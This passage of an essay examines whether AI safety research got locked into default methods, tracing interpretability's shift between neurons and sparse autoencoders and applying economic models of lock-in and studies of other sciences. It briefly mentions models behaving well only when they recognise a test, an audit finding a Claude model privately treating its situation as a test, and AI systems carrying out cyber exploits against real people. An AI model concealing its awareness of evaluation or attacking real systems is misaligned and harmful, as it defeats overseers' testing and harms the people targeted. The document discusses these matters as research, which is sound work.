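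In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed mixed had started with one job and developed others from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

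The 90% figure is hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023 because the models and tools differ, and because splitting each neuron into two poles makes it easier to find a single function for each pole. Cammarata says the number depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". A loose enough definition of an offshoot could also make almost any neuron look orderly. The InceptionV1 result is stronger evidence because changing only the architecture made such a large difference, but it concerns image models.

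*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports tests less open to this objection. The team studied a Qwen model in which each token (a word or part of one) passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would fire. Its predictions were right 95% of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and simulated its activity from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

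*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked the first of these results on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% claim, which is compatible with these results. But the results mean that someone who can read every neuron may still have to read hundreds of thousands of them to account fully for one token.

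That November, Anthropic published its own evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for an author of the Gospels. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains a pairing that otherwise seems arbitrary.

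In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning, since a neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

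Anthropic's main interpretability team was meanwhile moving away from full explanation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but over the previous year had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why. These reasons have little to do with whether neurons or autoencoder features are the better unit.

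### What happened to the other methods

Researchers never stopped studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite such studies from 2021 to 2026, several from the years when autoencoders were most popular. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly from neurons. This removed one of the main practical reasons for training an autoencoder first.

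Probing is older than the autoencoder boom and has outlasted it. Barez and colleagues date its most productive period to 2016–2019, when researchers in language processing used probes to test whether a network's activations contained grammatical information. Probes later beat autoencoders in DeepMind's test. They have also compared well with neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose the neurons. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered models about as well as trained methods. One known weakness of probes, which Naseem (2026) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, is that they may find information the model never uses.

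Causal methods test an explanation by changing something inside the model. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and sees whether the answer changes. Naseem describes this as the gold standard for establishing causes, but it takes a lot of computation at scale. Autoencoders did not replace causal methods, which researchers still needed to check whether a feature affected the model's behaviour. The new work on neurons also relies on causal methods.

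Models built to be interpretable have been less successful. In 2022 Anthropic tried an activation function called SoLU, designed to make neurons respond to separate concepts. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* reports that it raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis, without hurting performance. But it may also have hidden other features more deeply. Researchers still work on such designs, and Barez and colleagues cover several, including networks trained to have few connections. However, autoencoders could be used on models that companies had already built, while using a new architecture means persuading a company to train its next model differently.

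It is hard to say which of these programmes lost ground because the field uses the word "mechanistic" in several senses. *Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, describes four. In the narrow technical sense, "mechanistic" work makes a claim about causes, while in the broader technical sense it includes any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to one community, which formed separately from the language-processing researchers who had studied such questions for years, or to all interpretability research. The paper also describes how the older community came to adopt the newer one's label.

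This gave the newer community too much prominence in histories of the field. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, try to correct this by tracing autoencoders to 1990s work on sparse coding, and the study of networks' internal representations to the 1980s. Some of the apparent displacement was a change of name, since researchers might have called the same probing experiment "analysis" in 2018 and "mechanistic interpretability" in 2024. But a newcomer who searched only for the new term would have missed the earlier experiment and its lessons about what probes can prove.

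### Criticism of the whole programme

The most damaging criticism came from Nanda, one of the field's founders, who told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking. Cammarata replies that much of this pessimism came from studying the wrong unit, and that researchers who look at neurons directly can make quick progress with help from AI agents. His evidence bears on whether the parts are readable, but it does not yet show how to combine as many parts as inneratom-ai counted into an explanation that a person can use.

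Another objection is that readable parts may be the wrong thing to measure. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that people originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that developers had not foreseen. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. But text that an agent writes to activate one neuron is still different from the situations in which a model might deceive its users.

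Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence, and that interpretability takes resources other safety work could use. Defenders of interpretability can answer that behavioural testing has a similar weakness, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

A newer tool gives some support to this defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. *The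 Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts that the audited model never had. Because of this risk, the Anthropic team checked its findings with independent methods.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people want interpretability to do. An investigator who needs a lead can use an incomplete tool and then check the lead against other evidence. Someone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden aims needs a nearly complete explanation, and no method has come close to providing one. The pragmatic programme has largely settled for finding leads.

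### Was the field locked in?

DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority about seventeen months after Anthropic's first major paper on them. A field with strong lock-in would not have changed so fast. DeepMind's team published its own negative results after investing heavily in the method, and Goodfire went from training autoencoders to arguing that researchers could do without them. In the same month as DeepMind's report, Anthropic published major work on circuits that depended on sparse features, so the leading teams were not moving together.

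Switching was also easy. A researcher who left autoencoders for probes or neurons could keep the same models and computers and use most of the same skills. No large product depended on autoencoders, whereas companies have built their training sequences and data collection around preference training. Researchers could also be rewarded for overturning the default. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

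The belief behind sparse autoencoders lasted much longer than their time as the default method. From 2020, researchers treated superposition as the likely explanation for confusing neurons, and no serious challenge to it gained wide attention until 2026. According to Cammarata, the best-known example in image models was a single circuit that its discoverers had misread. The hypothesis had other support, including theoretical models and clear cases in language models. But once most researchers accepted it, they had little reason to spend months studying neurons they expected to be meaningless.

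The delay was partly due to a lack of tools. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' outputs with a technique introduced only that July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on a scale that would have been impractical in 2023. A researcher who had insisted on studying neurons in 2023 might have made no progress for three years.

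This excuse is weaker for the image models. Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 needed no more neurons and no new training data, and the architectural changes already existed for other purposes. Someone could probably have trained it years earlier. Nobody did, or at least nobody who drew the same conclusion, and this is the best sign in this history that researchers missed an easy and informative experiment because of an accepted assumption.

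## How can a popular method draw resources away from others?

People had good reasons to take up preference training and sparse autoencoders. Economists and others have described several ways such choices can still leave a field with too few people working on something it will later need. These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence from AI safety can support one and count against another.

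### Increasing returns

A method has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For example, each new user of preference training may add code, data or experience that the next user can draw on. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) set out what became the standard model of competition between two such methods. He published a revised version in 1989.

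In the model, people arrive one at a time and commit themselves to method A or method B. Half of them naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each picks whichever method currently offers more:

payoff = personal value of the method + r × number of earlier adopters

Suppose everyone values their preferred method at 10 and the other at 7, a taste advantage of 3, and each earlier adopter adds r = 0.5. Someone who prefers B would then choose as follows:

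| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | A's lead | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 13.5 | 16.5 | B |
| 18 | 13 | 5 | 16.0 | 16.5 | B |
| 19 | 13 | 6 | 16.5 | 16.5 | Tie |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 17.0 | 16.5 | A |

People abandon their own preference once the other method's lead exceeds the taste advantage divided by r, which here is 3 / 0.5 = 6. At a lead of exactly 6 they are indifferent, and if they then stick with their own taste, switching starts at a lead of 7.

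Until then, A's lead goes up by one when someone who prefers A arrives and down by one when someone who prefers B arrives, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count takes an average of k² tosses to reach a lead of k in either direction, so one method gets 7 ahead after an average of 49 adopters. The score might then be only 28 to 21, but everyone who arrives afterwards chooses the leader, so after another 500 arrivals it has 96% of all adopters. From a level start, each method has an even chance of winning, while a head start of three adopters raises a method's chance to 71%.

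The outcome depends much less on chance if most adopters prefer the same technology. A formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* implies that if 60% of new adopters prefer technology A, A wins about 94% of the time. Preference training probably had a similar advantage, since companies wanted it for their products from the beginning, so its success can be explained without a historical accident. Increasing returns may explain why people who would rather have worked on something else joined it too.

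In the example above, neither method is better for everyone. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters have the same tastes and end up with the worse method. Method A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each adoption. Method B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if those people had chosen it instead.

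The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that someone who foresaw this could profit by preventing it. The owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. In this example, a sponsor who acted at the start would have to pay early adopters a total of about 63 to make up the difference, after which B would attract people unaided. If the sponsor waited until A had 50 adopters, the total would be about 207. Puffert replies that people usually can't foresee the payoffs of a new method, and Paul David, who developed the idea of lock-in alongside Arthur, had pointed out that a field may become locked in before anyone knows them. A sponsor of AI safety research faces the same difficulty, because a rival method is cheapest to support early, when there is least evidence that it will work.

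Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. They found that the dramatic claims for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from dubious experiments, and cited studies in which Dvorak's advantage was no more than 2% to 6%. A popular method may likewise be about as good as its rivals, even if it had a lucky start and has increasing returns.

If increasing returns are strong in AI safety, newcomers should tend to join the programmes that already have the most people. If the default method grew suddenly for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a company releasing free preference data, it should later attract people who had been inclined towards a rival. It would count against this if newcomers chose programmes without regard to size, or if programmes of unequal size kept steady shares for years. The retreat from sparse autoencoders also fits the model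 poorly, because the model assumes that each person chooses only once, and interpretability researchers chose again.

The benefits of adoption may also level off, and Arthur noted that two methods can then share a market. In the first example, if the benefits stopped growing after five adopters, a popular method could offer at most 2.5 more than an unused one, which is too little to outweigh a taste worth 3.

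### Shared tools, benchmarks and hardware

A method can also benefit from tools that people built for something else. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the matrix multiplications that deep networks need. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, were very good at these calculations. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to classify images of cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

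Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules but cumbersome for neural networks. Symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence out of such rules, was the mainstream approach for much of that time. Hooker argues that it was popular partly because it suited these languages.

Neural networks now have the advantage that chip makers design for them. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers prefer to back methods that will last. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition. Training them went reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence chip makers, by writing algorithms for chips that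 are not yet widely available and so helping to create a market for those chips.

It is hard to know how many ideas have failed because of hardware, since, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two cases that help a little. Networks whose neurons fire in spikes, as biological neurons do, never became popular, in large part because they are difficult to run on standard hardware. But researchers also ignored another feature of biological neurons, the way they transform each input before adding it to the rest. Copying this feature would often take only one changed line of code, so hardware can't explain why researchers ignored it. Fishman and Hancox-Li think most researchers don't care whether a network resembles a brain.

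Hardware also doesn't explain why agent foundations is small, since mathematicians don't need thousands of graphics chips. Scientist AI does need them, but it could run on the same machines as the default. A lack of tools is a more plausible explanation for debate, which needs models that can argue. When Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed it around 2018, language models could barely hold a conversation. If this was holding debate back, research on it should have grown quickly once models could argue well. If it didn't, something else was probably responsible. The study of neurons did revive after AI agents made large experiments practical, which fits Hooker's account.

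Benchmarks may give a default method a similar advantage. When Fishman and Hancox-Li wrote, transformers, the design behind today's language models, led most language benchmarks and many image and speech benchmarks. Researchers can compare a new variant of preference training with earlier ones on existing tests, but those working on agent foundations may have no model to test, so their lack of a score isn't evidence that their work is worse. One way to check whether benchmarks have this effect is to see if a rival attracts more people after someone builds a benchmark that suits it.

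### Private incentives

Researchers might crowd into a large programme even if its tools were no better than a small one's, because of how they share the rewards. In Daron Acemoglu's 2011 model, as Klinger and colleagues describe it, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining an alternative. Most choose the dominant one, although society would be better off with more variety. The alternative is a kind of insurance, and the people who maintain it receive only part of its value.

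Suppose a year's work on the default method is worth 10 to society, and the researcher receives half of that in salary and reputation. A year's work on a rival is worth 100 if the default fails and nothing otherwise. If the default has a 20% chance of failing, the expected value of work on the rival is 20. But if the default does fail, hundreds of people will build on the rival and share the credit, so the original researcher will receive only a tenth of the value. The researcher can expect 5 from the default and 2 from the rival, and so chooses the default, even though its expected value to society is half that of the rival.

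This kind of incentive should hurt programmes that would matter mainly if present methods failed, such as scalable oversight. It should hurt them less if their researchers care more about making AI safe than about getting credit, and many people entered the field because they wanted to make AI safe. If grant-makers and researchers who say they want neglected work still choose the standard method as often as company employees do, Acemoglu's explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

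Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study a different problem, which arises even when researchers receive the full social value of what they discover. Take two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1.8. One person has a 37.5% chance of solving either problem. Two people working on the same problem have a 50% chance between them, since they partly duplicate each other's work, and each is equally likely to get the reward. (The paper's own example values the smaller problem at 1. A value of 1.8 makes the effect easier to see.)

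| Arrangement | Chance of solving the larger problem | Chance of solving the smaller problem | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the larger problem | 50% | 0% | 1.50 |
| One on each | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.80 |

Society does better if the two researchers work on different problems. But when both work on the larger problem, each can expect a reward of 0.75, and either one would get only 0.675 by moving to the smaller problem. So both stay, and society gets a sixth less than if they had split up. Anyone who joins a popular problem gains partly by lowering the other researchers' chances of getting the reward, and has no reason to take their loss into account.

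Crowding also affects which problems are left for later. With the paper's original values and only one round of research, the two arrangements are equally good. With two rounds, splitting up in the first round produces a total of 2.55, compared with 2.50, because it is more likely to leave the valuable problem for the second round, when both researchers can work on it. Competing researchers ignore most of this benefit because they share it with others. Also, when one team solves a problem, the others working on it must spend resources moving to a new one.

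To estimate the possible loss, Hopenhayn and Squintani assumed a plausible spread of problem values and researchers who never move. Under these assumptions, the best allocation produced up to about 20% more value than competition did. They think the losses can be much larger when researchers do move, though that also depends on their assumptions.

In AI safety, crowding of this kind would appear as several teams racing to publish nearly the same improvement to preference training, with the rest dropping their unfinished work when one succeeds. It would be less of a concern if teams in the same programme mostly solved different problems. Newcomers make everyone's work more useful in Arthur's model but get in one another's way in Hopenhayn and Squintani's. Both effects can occur in one programme, since a new team may release helpful code and also publish a result that another team was about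 to finish. If newcomers mainly get in the way, the programme becomes less attractive as it grows, which limits how far it can displace its rivals.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, people crowd into whatever offers the highest return. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that firms may also race towards easy projects that are worth less, because a rival might finish them first. But a second distortion in their model pushes firms towards difficult inventions if they can keep more of the value. So a company might neglect debate because it takes too long, or because competitors could copy it once it worked. It might also spend years on a hard problem if the solution would mainly help its own models.

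Companies' behaviour fits this mixed picture better than it fits impatience alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both paid for years of interpretability research that was unlikely to bring in revenue soon. A race for quick results could explain why Anthropic's team later turned to work with nearer-term benefits, but the team's leader gave safety reasons for the change. One could test these explanations by checking whether company teams take on shorter projects when a competitor starts working on the same topic.

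In AI research as a whole, Klinger and colleagues found that work involving companies tends to cover a narrower range of topics than academic work, and that company researchers specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing. This doesn't prove that commercial incentives caused the narrowing, because companies may have hired people who already worked on those methods. The study also doesn't cover AI safety separately.

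### Reviewing and credit

Researchers need other people to approve their papers, grants and job applications. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that this favours established frameworks. Reviewers trained in one approach tend to be sceptical of another. Grant-makers ask for preliminary results, which are much easier to produce with a method that already works. Prizes and professorships go to people who solve problems their colleagues already recognise.

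One of Mabrok's examples is Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who proposed a theory of how wings produce lift as early as 1894. Leading mathematicians at Cambridge dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider and partly because they wanted exact solutions, whereas German mathematicians accepted approximations that worked. Arthur needed six years and 14 rewrites to get his 1983 working paper published, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it. Both ideas were eventually accepted, so these cases show delay. Such stories also leave out the unorthodox papers that reviewers were right to reject, and Mabrok does not measure how often reviewers wrongly reject good ones.

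A rival method can lose funding because reviewers know it less well, even if they aren't hostile to it. Suppose proposals for the default method and a rival are equally good on average and vary equally in quality, and a funder supports only those it expects to be at least one standard deviation above average. Reviewers' judgments are typically off by half a standard deviation for the default, which they know well, and by two for the unfamiliar rival. They discount their first impressions of the rival's proposals, good or bad, to allow for this larger error. This makes the best use of what they know, but it means they rarely rate even an excellent rival proposal highly enough to fund it. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, about 13% of the default's proposals win funding, compared with 1.3% of the rival's.

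The gap in this example depends on the funder's high standard. If the funder supported anything that looked better than average, half of each group would get grants. So this kind of uncertainty should do the most harm when many applicants compete for few grants.

A funder could test whether specialists in the default method find rival proposals hard to assess by asking specialists in each programme to score the same set of proposals independently. If the default's specialists gave rival proposals scores closer to the average than the rival's own specialists did, or disagreed more among themselves, that would suggest they were having difficulty. If both groups ranked the proposals in much the same order and the rival's still scored badly, the rival's proposals would probably be weaker.

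Peer review may matter less in AI safety than in most sciences, because researchers post much of their work online and many of them work for companies. It matters most to doctoral students and academics, who need publications to get jobs. DeepMind's team and Cammarata did get attention for their criticisms of sparse autoencoders, but they were already well known and used the field's usual models and experiments. An unknown mathematician with a new theory of agency might find it much harder to get attention.

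### The cost of changing direction

A researcher who becomes convinced that a rival method is better may still stay with the standard one. In *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) treats scientists' choices as depending on their adjustment costs as well as their preferences. His earlier paper, *The Elasticity of Science*, deals with those costs. Much of the difficulty is the time that training takes. A graduate student spends years mastering one set of methods, and someone who changes fields loses part of the benefit of that training. David's account of lock-in, as Puffert describes it, counts such skills among the investments that people can't easily undo.

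A simple calculation shows how large an advantage a rival might need. Suppose a researcher has T productive years left, and changing direction uses up c of them. Changing pays only if the new programme is better by more than

c / (T − c)

If retraining takes two years, the rival method has to be 11% more productive to make up for the lost time when a researcher has 20 years left, and 67% more productive when they have five. Many AI safety researchers expect extremely capable systems within a few years, so even a 25-year-old may have little time left in which their work can matter. Someone who believes the important decisions will come within five years has good reason to keep using the methods they already know.

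The effort of switching also depends on how different the two programmes are. An engineer who knows RLHF can learn DPO fairly quickly, and interpretability researchers moved from autoencoders to probes without much trouble. Moving from either field to agent foundations may require several years of learning mathematics. The difficulty of switching should therefore do most to keep researchers from leaving a default method for the least familiar programmes, and very little to keep them from leaving for similar ones.

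A default can also make it easier for researchers to move between areas. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that computer vision specialists now feel able to read papers about language, because both fields use transformers. In AI safety, someone who has trained language models on preferences already knows much of what they would need to run an experiment on debate. Experienced people can change direction too, as the three researchers did when they moved from their own oversight proposals to engineering work on RLHF, although all three stayed within machine learning.

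New doctoral students have little specialised skill to lose by choosing a rival method. If the loss of such skill is the main thing keeping experienced researchers from switching, new students should choose rivals much more often than experienced researchers move to them, and the field should change gradually as older researchers leave. If new students choose the default just as consistently, its popularity probably comes from jobs, tools, reviewers or its merits.

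### When concentration is a gain

A large programme may attract people because it lets them achieve more. Developing a method takes a lot of initial work, but once one team has written the software or collected the data, thousands of others can use it with little extra effort. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) makes this point about the hardware lottery. Existing chips can hold back ideas that don't suit them, but they can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that people can test immediately, as happened with deep learning.

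Whether a field gains from concentrating on one method depends on what earlier adopters contribute. We can apply Arthur's first example to 100 researchers choosing between methods A and B. Half do better work with A and half with B. Each produces work worth 10 with their preferred method and 7 with the other. The table compares the total value of their work when they split evenly between the methods and when they all use one.

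| What each earlier adopter adds for later ones | Even split | All on one method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 of extra progress, without limit | 2,225 | 3,325 |
| 0.5 of extra progress, up to the 20th adopter | 1,790 | 1,745 |
| 0.5 of career benefit, with no extra progress | 1,000 | 850 |

If every adopter helps all later ones make progress, concentration produces almost 50% more progress, even though half the researchers are using the method that suits them less. If adopters only make one another's careers easier, for example by providing more sympathetic reviewers, concentration reduces progress by 15%. The two cases feel the same to someone choosing a topic, because both increase the personal benefit of joining the leader. The public code and data of preference training clearly help later research, since Tice and colleagues used them to test an entirely different idea.

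According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, complete concentration is best in Bryan and Lemus's model when researchers don't duplicate one another's work and can switch problems at no cost. They should then all work on the most valuable problem, solve it, and go on to the next. In AI safety this would mean putting everyone on preference training for now and turning to its successors later. The plan depends on people being able to switch quickly. If a rival method takes years to learn and nobody has kept working on it, there may be no one left to teach it.

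Liebowitz and Margolis would add that keeping a default is efficient if replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. That rule is sound for a company deciding what to do with its existing training system, but less helpful to a funder deciding whether to support a newer competing method, because the cost of replacing the default later depends partly on what the funder does now.

The middle row of the table is probably the most realistic, since the 500th user of a method is unlikely to help the next person as much as the fifth did. An even split is slightly better in that row, but individual choices may not lead to it. If A pulls 7 ahead while B has 13 or fewer adopters, everyone still joins A. Once B has 14, its supporters never have a reason to leave, however large A becomes. A rival can therefore keep its supporters without matching the default's size, as long as it has enough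 people to provide most of the benefits of scale for itself. The number required in a real programme could be well above or below 14. Arb Research estimated between one and ten full-time staff for Scientist AI.

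## What have studies of other sciences found about lock-in?

Most AI safety methods are less than fifteen years old, so we can't yet see how a standard method affects their field over several decades. Older sciences have much longer records of papers, grants and careers, which researchers have used to study whether established people and ideas keep newcomers out, and what it takes for a neglected idea to return.

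### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, and examined what happened next in their subfields.

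The team built each subfield around a paper that one of the scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, then found other papers on similar subjects by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. For example, it found 72 articles related to a 1998 paper from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory on how budding yeast forms spores. The method produced 3,076 small subfields, averaging 76 papers each by the year of the scientist's death. The team compared them with 31,142 subfields in which a similarly eminent scientist of about the same age was still alive.

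The comparison with subfields where the star lived is necessary because activity in most subfields rises and then declines anyway. Suppose yearly papers by outsiders, meaning scientists who had never written a paper with the star, fall from 10 to 8 in subfields where the star lives and from 10 to 8.7 where the star dies. Outsiders then publish about 9% more than they would have if the star had lived. The actual increase was 8.6%. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Collaborators wrote only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this work, followed a similar pattern.

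The extra papers were disproportionately ones that other scientists went on to cite heavily:

| Rank of paper by long-run citations | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | +38% |
| Next 4% | +26% |
| Next 20% | +13% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Bottom quarter | −3% |

The changes in the last three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's existing competitors. They took up the subfield's usual questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by about 14%, while papers that cited such work did not increase.

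Azoulay and his colleagues think the stars had deterred these outsiders more than blocked them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. After the stars died, outsiders' papers increased by 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by about 4%, which could be chance, in the others. Outsiders might reasonably have decided that challenging a famous expert was not worth it.

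The people left behind may also have kept outsiders away. Among the subfields of the most-cited stars, outsiders' papers increased by 22% where research was more varied and by 7% where it had settled on a narrow set of ideas. The increase was also smaller in subfields whose papers cited one another more than was typical, and in those with tighter groups of co-authors. None of these differences was statistically significant. The number of outsiders' papers also grew less where more of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels or written editorials. These are correlations, and a close-knit subfield may differ in other ways, such as having fewer questions left to answer.

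This study comes closest of those here to measuring crowding out, because the matched subfields show roughly what would have happened without the death. But it measures the influence of a person, who may have used several methods. The newcomers also did not publish more in total, because their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues do not conclude that dominant scientists are harmful overall, since a gatekeeper may help a new field build on shared assumptions and methods.

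### Why large fields keep citing the same papers

A field may also become harder to change because it grows. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans argue that when too many papers appear, readers and reviewers lack the time to understand new ideas and fall back on well-known work. Citation patterns across some 90 million papers fit this explanation. When a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that already have many, and the list of most-cited papers changes less. New papers rarely become highly cited, and the few that succeed gain attention quickly rather than gradually.

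Fields usually grow as they age, so it is difficult to tell whether size or age makes the ranking of their most-cited papers more stable. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot directly rule out the passage of time as the cause. They measured the correlation between the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the ranking in the next, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rose by 0.09 when a field published ten times as many papers, about as much as it rose with 15 years of ageing.

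Over several decades, ageing may therefore matter more than growth. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay responding to Chu and Evans, says that the number of papers in most disciplines has increased about 16-fold in fifty years. On the supplement's estimates, that much growth would raise the correlation by about 0.11, and fifty years of ageing by about 0.30. This calculation is rough because it assumes that every year has the same effect, but it suggests that keeping a field small would not be enough to keep it open to new ideas.

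The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that a new generation of researchers would solve the problem. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data, Chu and Evans followed the same authors over time. When the field was ten times larger, an author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers. The field's size when an author first published had far less effect than its current size. Experienced researchers seem to adjust to a crowded field much as newcomers do. This fits earlier research, cited by Azoulay and his colleagues, that found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

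Researchers can keep citing the same papers without being locked into a method. They might cite the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences to build on RLHF, to criticise it, or just to say where it came from. The most-cited papers may also stay the same because they are still the best. Finding out whether a canon is holding a field back requires evidence about the ideas it has displaced.

### How neural networks returned

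Neural networks are a useful case because their revival let researchers see what they had been neglecting. Interest in them collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what the simplest networks could not learn, in 1969. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the revival to a 1,100-page work that David Rumelhart and James McClelland published in the 1980s. Networks with hidden layers between input and output could overcome those limits, and backpropagation, a rediscovered algorithm, could train them.

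By the early 2000s neural networks had fallen out of favour again. They were slow to train on ordinary processors, and training often took several attempts and a lot of adjustment, and was not guaranteed to find the best solution. Support vector machines, a rival method, performed well and had mathematical guarantees. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), mainstream researchers widely considered deep networks impractical and theoretically inelegant. A small group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them.

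Neural networks came back suddenly. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a competition to identify objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. It had nearly the same design as a network LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was that it ran on graphics cards, which let its creators increase the number of adjustable parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, the year LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for it.

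People who work on unpopular methods can find this encouraging. Klinger and colleagues begin their study with a remark by the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who takes inspiration from backpropagation because for decades it was "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything". The small group's persistence helped, because experienced people were ready when the hardware and data arrived.

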